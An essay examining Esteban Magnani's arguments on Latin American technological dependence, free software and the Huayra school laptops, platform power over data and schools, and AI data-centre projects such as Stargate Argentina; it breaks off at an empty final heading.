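# Esteban Magnani on technological dependence and digital sovereignty in Latin America

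## Magnani's early case for free software

Esteban Magnani (born 1973) is an Argentine journalist and university teacher who writes about the politics and economics of digital technology. He argues that Argentina and its neighbours depend on foreign companies, mostly from the United States, for software, data storage and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He wants governments to regulate those companies and support public and free-software alternatives.

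Magnani studied communication at the University of Buenos Aires and took a master's degree in media and communication in London. He teaches in Buenos Aires and at the National University of Rafaela, where he directed the degree in audiovisual and digital media from 2016 to 2021, according to *Esteban Magnani*, a profile by the publisher Herder. He has written for the daily Página/12 and magazines such as Anfibia, and he presented the technology segment of the public television news from 2012 to 2015. He also contributed to *The Take*, Avi Lewis and Naomi Klein's documentary about Argentine workers who took over closed factories, according to a note to the interview *Datos y tecnología digital* (Ayala, 2021).

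Four terms recur in his work. Technological dependence is reliance on technology that others own and control, which lets them set its price, rules and uses. Digital sovereignty, which Argentine authors often call *soberanía tecnológica*, is a country's or community's ability to decide about its own data, software and computing infrastructure. A platform is a company whose digital system connects groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and records what they do. Free software is software that anyone may run, study, change and share; "free" refers to liberty, not price.

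Studying or changing a program requires its source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. Many companies sell programs without it, in a form that a machine can run but a person can hardly decipher. A city that buys such a program to manage its hospitals can use it and ask the supplier for new features. But without the source code and a free licence, the city cannot check what the program does with patient records, hire another firm to repair it, or give a copy to a neighbouring province. In *Tensión en la red*, Magnani (2014) uses the hospital example to argue that a city can share what it gets for public money if it spends that money on free software rather than a closed system.

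### Freedom and control in *Tensión en la red*

The title means "tension in the network", referring to the tension between freedom and control. Magnani begins with the cables that carry internet traffic (Part I, chapter 2). Someone in Almagro, a district of Buenos Aires, emails a neighbour through a service such as Gmail. The message travels to Las Toninas, a seaside town where the undersea cable comes ashore, then along the fibre ring around Latin America to Miami, and then to the email company's server. When the neighbour checks for mail, the message travels all the way back.

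The detour has an economic side. Many web services cost less in the United States than in Argentina, so demand for local services stays low, which limits investment and keeps local prices high. It also has a legal side, because the message enters a country whose laws, according to Magnani, protect citizens but not foreigners from surveillance. He draws on the documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013. They described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from companies including Google, Microsoft and Apple. Magnani's most telling example is Microsoft, which in 2012 advertised stronger encryption for its email service. According to an internal NSA memo from that December, the company and the FBI had already built a way around it.

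Those documents are good evidence that the agency had access. They give less support to Magnani's further claim that Washington encourages the network's centralised layout in order to control what flows through it. For that claim, he relies on the opinion of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks.

Magnani also worries about states' control over their own citizens. Chapter 3 covers China's censorship and SIBIOS, the biometric system that Argentina adopted in 2011. SIBIOS lets the security forces compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with those of the whole population, rather than only those of suspects as before. Magnani asks what a dictatorship would have done with it. He also asks why people object to SIBIOS while foreign companies collect far more, but he doesn't pursue the question. State surveillance is a difficulty for his position, because a state that gains control over its citizens'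 data can also use it to watch them. He concedes as much in chapter 4, when he discusses Brazil's plans for a cable to Russia, India, China and South Africa that would avoid the United States. He acknowledges that with China as a partner, independence from the United States would not amount to freedom.

The book covers Latin America at length. Chapter 4 follows Brazil's response to Snowden's disclosures, including a proposal to make companies store Brazilians' data inside the country. Magnani reports that even its supporters doubted it would stop companies from keeping copies elsewhere. Chapter 5 turns to Argentina, where the state was building telecommunications satellites and a fibre network planned to run 58,000 kilometres. By February 2014 the state had laid about 15,500 kilometres of fibre and secured nearly 13,000 more through purchases and exchange agreements.

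Magnani describes the regional plan in much less detail. He gives about two pages to a fibre ring that UNASUR, the union of South American states, hoped to build, and relies mainly on an interview with Emmanuel Jaffrot, an official of the Argentine programme. Those pages contain no budget, timetable or account of who would govern the ring. In the conclusion he writes that Argentina alone will struggle to change the industry but that a united region could, though he does not work out how.

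In chapter 5, Magnani describes sovereignty as "not a destination but a way of travelling", which a country pursues by learning how the technology works. For the short and medium term, he recommends encryption and free software.

Magnani devotes Part II to the case for free software. After a short history of commercial computing, he turns to Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stallman's laboratory had altered its printer's software to notify people when their pages were ready. In 1980 a new Xerox printer arrived without source code, and Stallman could not make the same change. He later founded a free-software movement and worked with lawyers to write a licence that lets anyone modify a program but requires modified versions to stay free. Linus Torvalds adopted that licence for Linux, the operating system core he began in 1991.

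Banco Credicoop, an Argentine bank, ran into Stallman's problem on a larger scale. The supplier of an internal program ended support and told the bank to buy a new version, but offered no way to transfer the existing database. Nobody else had the right to change the code. The bank hired Gcoop, a software cooperative, to write a replacement that the bank itself would control. The case is persuasive, but Magnani had ties to Gcoop, whose Pablo Vannini commented on his manuscript and helped to fund the book.

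Magnani then lists the general advantages of free software. Outsiders can inspect it for hidden access. Governments save on licences. Brazil reported in 2008 that it had saved almost 170 million dollars, and France estimated in 2010 that a free office suite saved it about 300 million euros. Local programmers gain work and knowledge. Old printers and monitors stay usable because someone can write new software for them.

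Some of these claims need qualifying. Magnani counts the licence fees saved but does not subtract the cost of retraining staff or converting files. Inspecting the code helps only if somebody competent does it, and he admits that a free licence does not guarantee a good product without an active community. His claim that Linux has no viruses is too strong. One explanation he reports is that Linux has too few users to be worth attacking, and if that is right, the advantage would shrink as more people used it.

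### Huayra and the school laptops

Argentina had a chance to try the idea on a large scale when the national government launched Conectar Igualdad ("Connect Equality") in 2010, a program that gave small laptops to pupils in state secondary schools. By Magnani's count, it had handed out 3.8 million by the end of 2013. Pupils who finished school kept theirs under a 2011 decree cited in the Boletín Oficial, the official gazette.

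Huayra ("wind" in Quechua) was the programme's own operating system, based on Debian, a long-established free version of Linux. Accounts differ on where it was developed. In an interview, Convergencia Latina's *Huayra*, project coordinator Javier Castrillo placed its origin inside ANSES, the social security administration. The civil-rights association ADC (2023) instead credits the research area of Educ.ar, the state company that produces digital material for schools, and dates the system to 2012. *Conectar Igualdad, de su apogeo a su vaciamiento*, a history of the programme, gives Castrillo's stated aim as technological sovereignty and describes Huayra as an attempt to break the Windows monopoly.

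The system had features that a general-purpose product would probably have lacked. Before its release on the laptops, enREDando's *Políticas soberanas del software* reported that it came with Educ.ar's teaching material and software for robotics, music and digital radio. Pupils could send files directly from one machine to another, so they could share work at home without the school network. Convergencia Research's *Huayra* (2014) counted 1,500 applications in version 1.1.

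Each laptop carried both Huayra and Windows, and the user chose between them when switching it on. DesdeLinux's *Conectar Igualdad netbooks will have a new Linux distro made in Argentina* reported an announcement by the programme's director, Silvina Gvirtz, that Huayra would start by default in 2013. Magnani confirms that machines did so in the last months of that year. Supporters of the double system said that teachers and pupils who already knew Windows should be able to keep using it. Opponents of a similar arrangement in the city of Buenos Aires replied that it wasted a historic chance to introduce a generation to computing and free software at the same time.

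Magnani was a participant in the programme he praises, though this does not make his account false. He discloses in the book's conclusion that he had worked for Educ.ar since late 2012, and says that he held the same views before then. He also lists the Huayra community among the book's crowdfunding backers.

In 2016, after a change of government, a decree moved Conectar Igualdad from ANSES to Educ.ar. Work on the Huayra operating system continued there, and Guma (2021), a sociologist who wrote a thesis on education policy, was on the team in 2016 and 2017. The laptops for secondary schools under a later national scheme, the Juana Manso plan, had only Huayra installed. In his 2021 interview with Ayala, Magnani called this very good news. He said that people would stop treating Windows as if nothing else existed, and that anyone who wished could read the code and see what happened behind the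 screen.

The government relaunched Conectar Igualdad by decree in January 2022, but the programme's position weakened after Javier Milei became president in December 2023. Castillo, Bregman and other left-wing deputies (2023) proposed a resolution expressing concern about government intervention in Educ.ar and its possible privatisation. An administrator appointed by the government in November 2024 now runs the company. In April 2025 another decree moved the laptop programme from the education secretariat to Educ.ar (Boletín Oficial, 2025). The official reason was that Educ.ar had the necessary technical and human resources (El Cronista, *Cambia Conectar Igualdad*, 2025).

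Those resources were shrinking. Two voluntary retirement schemes cut Educ.ar's staff to 172, according to Particle News' *Argentina extends intervention of Educ.ar through 2027 to complete overhaul* (2026), which summarizes the decree keeping the administrator in place until February 2027. The wider education budget was also falling. The National University of Hurlingham (UNAHUR, 2025) found that the cuts were steepest in Milei's first year but had not ended by mid-2025.

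A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia entry *Huayra GNU/Linux* lists Huayra as discontinued, with 6.5 as the latest version. The entry is weak evidence that the government project has ended, and it still names Educ.ar as the current developer. Most likely, the laptop programme survives as an office with a budget line, but work on its operating system has stopped.

### What readable code leaves unsolved

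Magnani himself describes the hardware problem in Part II. The city of Buenos Aires had its own scheme, the Plan Sarmiento, which had given 160,000 laptops to primary pupils by the end of 2013. The laptops came with both Windows and Debian, but the city connected its schools by WiMax, a kind of long-range wireless. Intel made the WiMax hardware and supplied the closed program that controlled it for Windows only. Pupils who started their laptops in Debian could not get online at school, which made the system nearly useless in the classroom even though all of its own code was open to inspection.

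Encryption does not fully solve this problem either. Pablo Etcheverry, a government computing official whom Magnani interviewed, recommends it as a layer of protection on untrusted hardware. It works against someone who taps the cable, but much less well if the machine itself is compromised. The machine has to decrypt the message for its owner to read it, and Magnani notes that a spy may reach the text at that point.

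The maintenance of Huayra counts both for and against Magnani's case. When Credicoop's supplier ended support, the law barred anyone else from taking over. If Educ.ar has stopped work on Huayra, a province, a university or a cooperative may lawfully continue it, which is what the free licence was for. But somebody has to pay the programmers, and a school whose laptops no longer receive security updates is in much the same position whichever licence it holds. Magnani saw this danger in 2014, when he warned that each new administration tends to scrap national policies, but his remedy still relied on the state, as the only actor able to shift the market on a large scale.

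Volunteers are a partial substitute at best. Gui Iribarren, who helped run a community internet network in the Paraná delta, told Magnani that 90 per cent of the effort was social and 10 per cent technical, and that the social part wore people out.

Users may be the hardest problem. Magnani cites rough estimates that Windows runs on about 90 per cent of desktop computers and Linux on barely 2 per cent. He blames habit and marketing more than quality. He recalls teaching himself to use a mouse as a child while holding it back to front, then needing another half hour to relearn it when an adult turned it round. He concludes that people mostly find easy what they are used to. But he adds that a change of habit is justified only when the new tool saves time or does more. Huayra did neither in any obvious way for a pupil who wanted to write an essay. Counts of laptops delivered do not show which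 system pupils chose when they had both.

Magnani replies that people learn from free software. He told Ayala that those who use it move a little way out of the passive use of technology, and that those who adapt it acquire knowledge the country needs. The book's best support for this comes from Quintana, a small town in Córdoba province where families helped build a community network. The network brought a usable connection to the school and to the homes of pupils who had just received their laptops. For many of those families the laptop was their first computer, and they had helped make it useful.

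But what they learned there came from building a network, and it is not clear that merely using Huayra would have had the same effect. In the same interview Magnani says that, for the user, free programs work basically the same way as those on Windows. If so, a pupil who only writes essays learns about as much from either, and the people who benefit are the few who open the code and the programmers who maintain it. Whether anyone else benefits depends on whether a teacher has the time and training to show them how the software works.

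## How platforms gain power over data and public services

Between 2018 and 2021, Magnani shifted his focus from the programs people run to the data companies collect from them, and he tried to explain how so few companies came to hold so much data. Free software on a laptop doesn't prevent this collection. A pupil who does all her homework on a laptop running Huayra can still leave a record of it with Google if her class meets on a website Google owns.

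Magnani's fullest account of how platforms gain power is "Internet: del sueño democratizador al paraíso neoliberal" (roughly, "from democratic dream to neoliberal paradise"), a 2020 essay in *Internet, redes sociales y big data*, a collection by Linares, Pulleiro and colleagues. He takes most of the early steps in his argument from *Platform Capitalism* by the Canadian economist Nick Srnicek. His account of what happens once companies have the data draws mainly on the Harvard social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* he reviewed, also in 2020. The application to schools is largely his own.

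### From the dot-com crash to targeted advertising

Srnicek begins with overaccumulation, the Marxist term for when owners of capital have surplus money but stop reinvesting it because they do not expect a high enough profit. In the 1990s, manufacturing was struggling, governments had loosened their controls, and the internet seemed to promise better returns. Technology shares rose by about 300 per cent between 1997 and 2000. Then some investors panicked, others followed, and thousands of companies failed. The cables, servers and software that others had paid for remained, and the few surviving companies had almost no competitors.

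Google at first had no obvious way to make money. Sergey Brin and Larry Page had built a search engine that ranked a page by how many other pages linked to it, much as scholars judge a paper by its citations. The engine also learned from each search, so charging for searches would have driven away the users it learned from. According to Magnani's *Educación y tecnologías. Adentro de la caja* (2020), a chapter on schools in the pandemic, the founders had promised never to sell advertising the way the mass media did. In 1999 they considered selling the company for 750,000 dollars. The dot-com crash left them little choice but to sell advertising.

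Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that turn records of behaviour into predictions and sell them. Google needed some of its records to improve its search engine and used the rest to predict who would click on which advertisement. A hotel in Mexico could then pay to reach only people who had just been looking for flights there.

In *Reseña de The age of surveillance capitalism*, his review of Zuboff's book, Magnani (2020) writes that Google took in 86 million dollars from advertising in 2001 and 3.5 billion in 2004, the year it went public. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in 161.9 billion in 2019, more than 80 per cent of it from advertising. The 2019 figure matches Alphabet's annual report, but the earlier two are slightly off. Google's filings give 86 million as its revenue from all sources in 2001, and about 3.19 billion for 2004. The filings still support his point,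 since they show that revenue grew 37-fold in three years.

Newspapers could not keep up with Facebook, Magnani says, because Facebook's users write the posts themselves. A newspaper has to pay journalists to write something that attracts readers, then sells the readers' attention to advertisers. He compares Facebook's position to owning a bakery and getting the flour free. By 2018 Facebook and Google had about 60 per cent of the world's digital advertising.

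### Why rivals stay out

People go to the platform where their friends are, or where they will find more drivers or available rooms. Each person who joins makes the service more valuable to other users, and this network effect favours the largest provider. The leading companies also hold years of data that a newcomer lacks, and they can buy promising competitors.

Some platforms can sell at a loss for years. Magnani's example is Uber, which had lost about 8 billion dollars by the time it first published its accounts in 2017. In a revised version of the essay for the university coursebook *Cultura, sociedad y tecnologías digitales* (Diviani, Magnani and colleagues, 2023), he adds that Uber's fares in Buenos Aires were at first so low that many taxis left the streets. By 2022 an Uber cost more than a taxi, but taxis had become hard to find.

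Magnani overstates these barriers. His revised essay defines the network effect as a natural tendency to monopoly, but it need not lead to one, since a passenger can keep two ride apps on one phone and a driver can work for both. The essay itself includes two counterexamples. Mark Zuckerberg blamed Facebook's troubles in 2022 partly on TikTok, a rival that had started without Facebook's users or data. Uber, despite its investors' money, gave up in China and made a deal with its local competitor, Didi. Both challengers had very rich backers, though, so their success is weak evidence that an Argentine start-up could do the same.

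### Had advertising reached its limit?

Srnicek argues that companies cannot keep spending more on advertising if the economy barely grows. Magnani adds that competition among Google, Facebook and Amazon keeps pushing down the price of attention. Shareholders still expect the old growth rates, so the platforms have to find new markets. Magnani lists cloud services (storage and computing power rented over the internet), education, health and finance.

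His evidence was Alphabet's results for the last quarter of 2019. Revenue rose 17 per cent to 46.1 billion dollars but was 2 per cent below forecasts, and the shares fell 3.8 per cent. Advertising brought in 37.9 billion dollars and the cloud business only 2.6 billion, but the cloud business had grown by 53 per cent.

Nearly seven years later, advertising is still growing. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google's revenue from "search and other", which is mostly advertising, at 63.4 billion dollars for the third quarter of 2026, up 12 per cent in a year. That is more than Alphabet's total revenue in the quarter that Magnani analysed. YouTube's advertising revenue rose 9 per cent, according to Cobb's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11% over nine months* (2026) reports that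 advertisers also paid 4 per cent more per click. However, Google showed 14 per cent fewer advertisements on its partners' sites.

Magnani was right that Alphabet would expand into cloud computing. Its cloud revenue doubled in a year to 30.7 billion dollars, about twelve times the figure for late 2019, and cloud's share of total revenue has risen from 6 to 24 per cent. But the business grew because other companies wanted to rent computing power for artificial intelligence, not because advertising had stalled. Advertising money kept coming in. For anyone who shares Magnani's worries, this is worse than his explanation, because a company expanding from a strong position has no reason to leave the schools alone when advertising does well.

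In finance, by contrast, a government with power over Facebook held back the company's project before it launched. In 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that people could send as easily as a message. US senators asked why they should trust Facebook with it, and critics asked how anyone would prevent money laundering. Facebook postponed the launch, and in the revised essay Magnani wrote that the project seemed abandoned.

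### Predicting people and persuading them

Zuboff argues that companies use data to steer people as well as to sell advertisements, because they discovered that steering people as they act is the best way to predict what they will do. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which players walk around a real city to catch cartoon creatures. Shops paid a fee for each visitor the game brought in.

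She traces the ambition to B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who trained rats with levers, food and electric shocks. Skinner held that people differ from rats only in the number of variables that govern them, and that what we call freedom is our ignorance of those variables. Magnani admires the book but writes that it never gives readers the theory they are waiting for, one that explains how data can break human behaviour down but does not reduce a person to a predictable machine.

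The complaint is fair, though Magnani does not supply the theory either. His chapter on schools has the beginnings of an answer, that data predict the behaviour of millions of people statistically. An advertiser makes money if three people in a hundred click instead of two, and doesn't need to know in advance which three. This kind of prediction leaves people as free as before, and it gives much less reason to talk about control, which Magnani often does. In 2021 he told Ayala that life under the next generation of mobile networks would resemble Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, with digital rather than genetic manipulation.

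Magnani's book *La jaula del confort* ("The Comfort Cage", 2019) asks in its subtitle who makes your decisions. In the introduction to their collection, Linares and colleagues credit him with two arguments. The first is that platforms profit from what people do together without pay, an idea close to David Harvey's "accumulation by dispossession". The second draws on neuroscience, which they say gives companies tools for manipulation but can also help people think of alternatives. Social networks prompt reactions before users consciously think, and constant interruptions keep complex things from entering long-term memory. The claim that phones ruin people's concentration is more plausible than the claim that they change people's votes.

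Magnani's main example of influence on voting is Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that profiled American voters for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. As he described it to Ayala, the campaign first ruled out the states Trump could not win. Elsewhere it looked for people it might persuade, inferred their personalities from their online habits, and wrote messages to suit each type. It also wanted some Democrats to stay at home. Black voters saw Facebook posts that no one else could see, about things Hillary Clinton had said about Black Americans. Magnani cites an investigation by the British broadcaster Channel 4, which found a correlation between the firm's leaked databases and the neighbourhoods where the Black vote fell.

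The correlation is decent evidence of whom the campaign targeted, but Black turnout might have fallen anyway in the first presidential election since 2004 without Barack Obama on the ballot, so it is poor evidence that the posts kept anyone from voting. In October 2020, Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, reported the findings of her inquiry into the firm. It had mostly used common methods, its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and some people inside the company were sceptical of them.

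Later research also gives reason to doubt that detailed voter profiles, which Cambridge Analytica sold, add much persuasive power. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested targeted political messages in survey experiments. Matching the message to the person helped in some cases, but they found no further gain from matching on more than one trait.

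Nobody has shown that the profiling had any effect on the vote, although, as Magnani points out, Trump won narrowly, so even a tiny effect could have mattered. In *Big data y política*, Magnani (2017) was more careful about an earlier election, writing that it was impossible to know exactly how well Obama's digital campaign had worked.

### Google in the classroom

The school example is the best part of the argument, and it needs no theory of manipulation. A government wants to modernise its schools but has no money. Google or Microsoft offers a complete service at a low price or for free. The school accepts, and data on its pupils' work, difficulties and interests starts to pass through the company's servers. Because nobody in the country has to build or maintain the service, nobody there learns how, and a few years later the school is less able to leave than when it signed.

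The pandemic sped this up. When schools closed in 2020, teachers used whatever they had, from WhatsApp and email to Zoom and Google Classroom. Magnani draws on Naomi Klein's argument in *The Shock Doctrine* that a sudden crisis allows changes people would otherwise resist. He accepts that people in an emergency don't stop to ask who made the tools they use, but he worries that the choice will be harder to undo once there is time to think. He told Ayala that parents in Catalonia began to question an arrangement with Google only when they had to consent to it.

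Magnani is less convincing on what the companies do with the data. He says they take all of it and that in a few years it may help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and what commission to charge on a rented flat. He gives no example of this, and the Catalan case is about consent. Even if a law banned such uses, the school would depend on its supplier as much as before. The loss of local skill is the stronger point because it holds even if the company keeps all its promises.

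Magnani's alternative is Moodle, a free software program for running courses, which universities across Argentina host on their own servers. Their students can take courses without giving data to a foreign company, and the work and knowledge stay in the country, a benefit he attributes to free software in general. Teachers and students can also help decide how the system develops, instead of accepting what Silicon Valley engineers designed for other conditions.

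Network effects are also weaker in education, which helps Magnani's case. Education is one of the few markets where a public body can choose the platform people use. A student can hardly give up WhatsApp while all her friends are on it, but a university can move a whole course to Moodle by telling everyone enrolled to log in there.

Unlike a university, however, a village primary school has no computing department, and Magnani does not say who would run the schools' servers or what that would cost. Somebody would also have to protect the pupils' records from the state that stores them, the same problem he encountered with the biometric system in 2014.

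### TikTok, 5G and Facebook

In the 2021 interview, Magnani says the United States already treats foreign technology the way he thinks Latin America should. It lobbied other countries not to use Chinese equipment for 5G mobile networks. A 5G network can connect far more devices at once than earlier networks, so cars, washing machines and toys can all send data through it, and whoever controls the network can reach information from beyond their own borders. Trump even wanted to ban TikTok, which Magnani describes as an app for children and teenagers to post dances a few seconds long. Yet he says that if a Latin American government asked whether Facebook and Twitter were good for its country, people would think the question crazy, or worthy of a totalitarian state.

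Magnani has a point about the double standard. If the United States can reasonably worry about TikTok, a smaller country can reasonably worry about the social network where its political debate takes place. But American suspicion of TikTok doesn't prove that TikTok does harm, let alone that Facebook does. A government may also want to remove a platform for worse reasons than sovereignty.

Brazil has since tested this prediction. In August 2024 its Supreme Court suspended X, formerly Twitter, after the company defied court orders. Elon Musk, who owns X, called the judge a dictator, much as Magnani would have expected. But the company gave in, and Brazilians had the service back within six weeks. A country of Brazil's size has more power over a platform than Magnani suggested in 2021, at least while the company wants to keep its users there. It is unclear whether Uruguay or Paraguay could do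 the same.

### What Magnani asks of governments

Magnani's proposals are small compared with the problem he describes, and he sees little hope in individual solutions. He uses Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and recommends keeping social networks off the phone and searching with DuckDuckGo, which records almost nothing about its users. But he regards these steps as harm reduction, and he admits that people who refuse to use Google, Zoom or WhatsApp may lose their jobs.

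Magnani therefore wants the state to issue public warnings about phones and to introduce some form of regulation. He told Ayala that the state makes sure food is safe and its ingredients are labelled, and does the same for medicines. But it doesn't regulate phones or even warn people about them, he said, although everyone carries one and it works like an open bag of sweets. He also suggests that school systems take up UNICEF's recommendations on children and screens.

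Magnani doesn't say what the label on an app would list, and the comparison with medicine is harder to apply than it looks, because every box of a medicine has the same contents while a social network shows each user something different and changes it by the hour. An inspector would need continuing access to the company's systems.

Magnani makes his regional proposal in one sentence of the interview. He says people most need a state that understands what is happening, or a regional community like the one the European Union is attempting, or better still a global one, that could think about the problem and provide alternatives. His 2020 essay proposes no remedy. It also hardly discusses Latin America, mentioning only delivery apps such as Rappi and the Argentine company Mercado Libre, which had joined the Libra project.

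By the time of the revision in Diviani and colleagues, Magnani had in mind the European Union's Digital Markets Act. Among other things, the law requires interoperability, so that people can reach the same service through different apps or platforms. Magnani calls regulation of this kind the only thing working against further concentration. The European Union can pass one law for 27 countries and fine a company that ignores it, but no Latin American body has that power, and Magnani does not say which one should get it.

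## Artificial intelligence and data centres in Argentina since 2023

Magnani's subject changed again once artificial intelligence became the industry's largest expense. The headline of an Infobae interview published on 21 November 2026 quotes him calling AI a game of Russian roulette that will take the economy down with it if it goes off. He now worries about companies that spend money they may never earn back, whereas in 2020 his concern was companies that made enormous profits from other people's data.

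Magnani told the interviewer, Nataniel Peirano, that as a technology journalist he ends up talking more about economics than about what the technology can do. He says his book *La mano invisible detrás del algoritmo* ("The Invisible Hand behind the Algorithm") is about what remains when the smoke clears: some useful tools, and a lot of bubbles, swindles and promises nobody will ever keep.

Magnani says everyone in Silicon Valley wants to repeat the success of Google and Meta, and has found that even an unworkable product can make a lot of money while the funding lasts. Much of that funding goes into data centres, the buildings full of servers used to train and run AI systems. He says this spending is larger, relative to the economy, than past spending on railways, which produced a bubble although nobody doubted that trains were useful. To earn the money back, AI would have to become far cheaper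 and far better, and bring an enormous rise in productivity. The income would have to come from wages, with companies dismissing staff and paying for AI subscriptions instead. If enough companies did this, he says, they would have no customers left.

Magnani expects trouble whether AI disappoints or succeeds, a dilemma absent from his essays on platforms. Facebook got its material free from its users. An AI company also learns from text that other people wrote, but it pays for chips and electricity every time someone asks a question. His earlier argument about overaccumulation, an idea he borrowed from Srnicek to explain the dot-com boom, still fits the AI boom quite well.

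### Is it a bubble?

Magnani's railway comparison looks wrong as he states it. AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026), an article about a market report by the investment fund Andreessen Horowitz, puts the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 416 billion dollars in 2025 and nearly 777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.5 per cent of US output, whereas British railway building peaked at around 7 per cent of national income in 1847. But Magnani only needs the weaker point that a useful technology can attract far too much money, which the railways do show.

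The AI sector would need to earn about 6 trillion dollars a year by 2031 to justify the planned investment, according to an estimate by the consultancy Bain cited in Política Argentina's *¿La inteligencia artificial está en una burbuja por los data centers?* (2026). *La inteligencia artificial se enfrenta a su mayor prueba de rentabilidad* (García Villarejo, 2026) reports that Bain and the research firm Gartner both warn of a revenue gap of several trillion dollars.

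Six trillion dollars is roughly a tenth of what the world's workers now earn in a year, so Magnani is right to look for the money in payrolls. But the collapse he predicts does not follow. Some of the income could come from work that nobody does today, and the wages a company saves become profits, lower prices or other people's pay, and people spend much of that money. The danger is in who gets the money and how quickly others lose it, and a government can do something about both.

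Magnani's claims about finance are better supported. The big technology companies pay for most of their building out of profits, but AgendAR reports that a growing share comes from debt, so losses could reach lenders as well as stockholders. Magnani told Infobae that Deutsche Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England all warn of a "correction" at the very least. However, a correction is a fall in the price of overvalued assets, which can happen without an economy-wide collapse.

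There is also good evidence of demand for what the data centres produce. AgendAR reports that renting an A100, an Nvidia chip several generations old, costs at least as much as it did in January 2026, although many expected such chips to be obsolete within three or four years. The doubling of Google's cloud revenue is further evidence of demand. Some of that demand is circular, since AI developers pay for computing with investors' money, so it doesn't show whether the final customers will pay enough.

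AI already does a lot of valuable work, and it is improving too fast for anyone to say confidently which promises about it will not be fulfilled. A fall in share prices would not show that AI was useless, just as the crash of 1847 did not show that trains were useless.

A fall is not certain, either. In *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, Kayser-Bril (2026) suggests that if investors keep investing without profits and nothing bursts, perhaps there was no bubble, and classical economics may be a poor guide to what is happening.

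A crash might worsen Latin America's dependence. If it left as few survivors as the dot-com crash did, Argentina would have fewer companies to buy from.

### Stargate Argentina

President Javier Milei sees the spending as an opportunity. In July 2024, he told the television host Alejandro Fantino that Argentina has far more programmers than people realise, because they all get paid abroad. He said it also has energy, large stretches of land, and cold weather in the south, which makes servers cheaper to cool (quoted in Rikap, 2026, *Teoría de la dependencia digital*). Demian Reidel, then his lead adviser on the subject, added the country's peaceful nuclear programme to the list (Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

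The largest project to come out of this policy is Stargate Argentina. On 10 October 2025, a fortnight before the midterm elections, Milei's office announced a data centre in Patagonia with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts and an investment of up to 25 billion dollars. The partners were OpenAI, the US maker of ChatGPT, and Sur Energy, an Argentine energy and infrastructure company. The project would use RIGI, an incentive regime that Argentina's Congress created in 2024 for investments of at least 200 million dollars. RIGI cuts the tax on profits from 35 to 25 per cent, fixes tax, customs and currency rules for 30 years, and lets investors take disputes to international arbitration.

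OpenAI's statement was much more cautious than the government's. In *Argentina’s AI opportunity* (2025), the company wrote that it had signed a letter of intent "to explore" a large data centre. Sur Energy would lead a group of investors and find a cloud company to join it. OpenAI welcomed "the potential opportunity to become an offtaker", meaning a customer that agrees in advance to buy a facility's output, which here would be the processing power needed to train and run AI systems.

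Emiliano Kargieman, a co-founder of Sur Energy, described a firmer deal. Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said that the letter committed OpenAI to buying the compute. He said the money to build would come from investment funds and was plentiful. He hoped to start construction in 2026 and open early in 2027. If OpenAI's wording is accurate, those funds would be lending to a project whose customer had not committed to buying anything.

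So far nobody has built anything. In May 2026 the Economy Ministry acknowledged that it had nothing to back up the announcement. Darío Clemente, who tracks RIGI for the environmental organisation FARN, counted 17 approved projects and 23 under evaluation, none of them Stargate. He thought a more generous "Super RIGI" could revive it. By September, according to AgendAR, there was still no known investment decision, and nobody had named the cloud company that was supposed to help build and run the site.

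Other investors have since become interested in Patagonia. InfoMoney's *Frio e terras baratas* (2026), a Reuters report, describes early-stage data centre projects that are advancing with little public attention, while opposition campaigns delay the industry elsewhere. Stargate may well fail without settling who controls such sites.

### Who would control it

In 2014 Magnani judged a technology by whether its users could inspect it, change it and switch suppliers. His test also applies to a data centre, but the answer differs for the land, energy, chips, models and data.

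Argentina would have the most control over the land and the energy. Sur Energy was considering sites in Neuquén, Río Negro and Chubut, and under the constitution the provinces own their natural resources, including the water. A company formed by Sur Energy and the unnamed cloud provider would run the site. The Argentine companies Central Puerto and Genneia were to supply the power, but the Buenos Aires Times could confirm only a memorandum of understanding with Genneia.

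That control comes with most of the environmental impact. Running at full capacity all year, the centre would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, some 3 per cent of Argentina's current electricity consumption. The geographer Pohl Schnake (2026) points out in *La IAG en el debate de un metabolismo social energívoro* that the technology companies themselves no longer hide how much energy they need. Kargieman said that a closed cooling circuit would greatly reduce water use. FARN's observatory describes the project, like every RIGI project, as "totally opaque", so nobody outside it can check his claim.

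The chips would come from abroad and account for most of the cost. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs 50 to 60 billion dollars, about 35 billion of it for Nvidia's products. Stargate Argentina would be half that size and cost about 25 billion dollars. If the proportions are the same, well over half of that money would go back out of the country to pay for equipment. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, so the US government would also have some control over whether Argentina could get replacements.

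OpenAI would presumably decide which models ran on the capacity it bought. In its statement, it does not set aside any compute for Argentine universities, companies or public agencies. A researcher in Neuquén might live beside one of the largest computers in the world and still have to rent time on it online from a company in California, as users elsewhere would.

Keeping the servers in Argentina would also protect data less than one might expect. With a server in Patagonia, an email could avoid the detour through Miami that Magnani complained of in 2014, but the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, allows American authorities to demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it. OpenAI was also discussing the use of ChatGPT by government employees and research institutions. That could put public records into a foreign company's system even if the data centre were never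 built, and it resembles Magnani's account of Google in the classroom far more closely than the data centre does.

RIGI would make the arrangement hard to change. If a government elected in 2031 decided that the project paid too little for its privileges, it could not raise the project's taxes until the 2050s without facing a claim for compensation.

### The case for hosting

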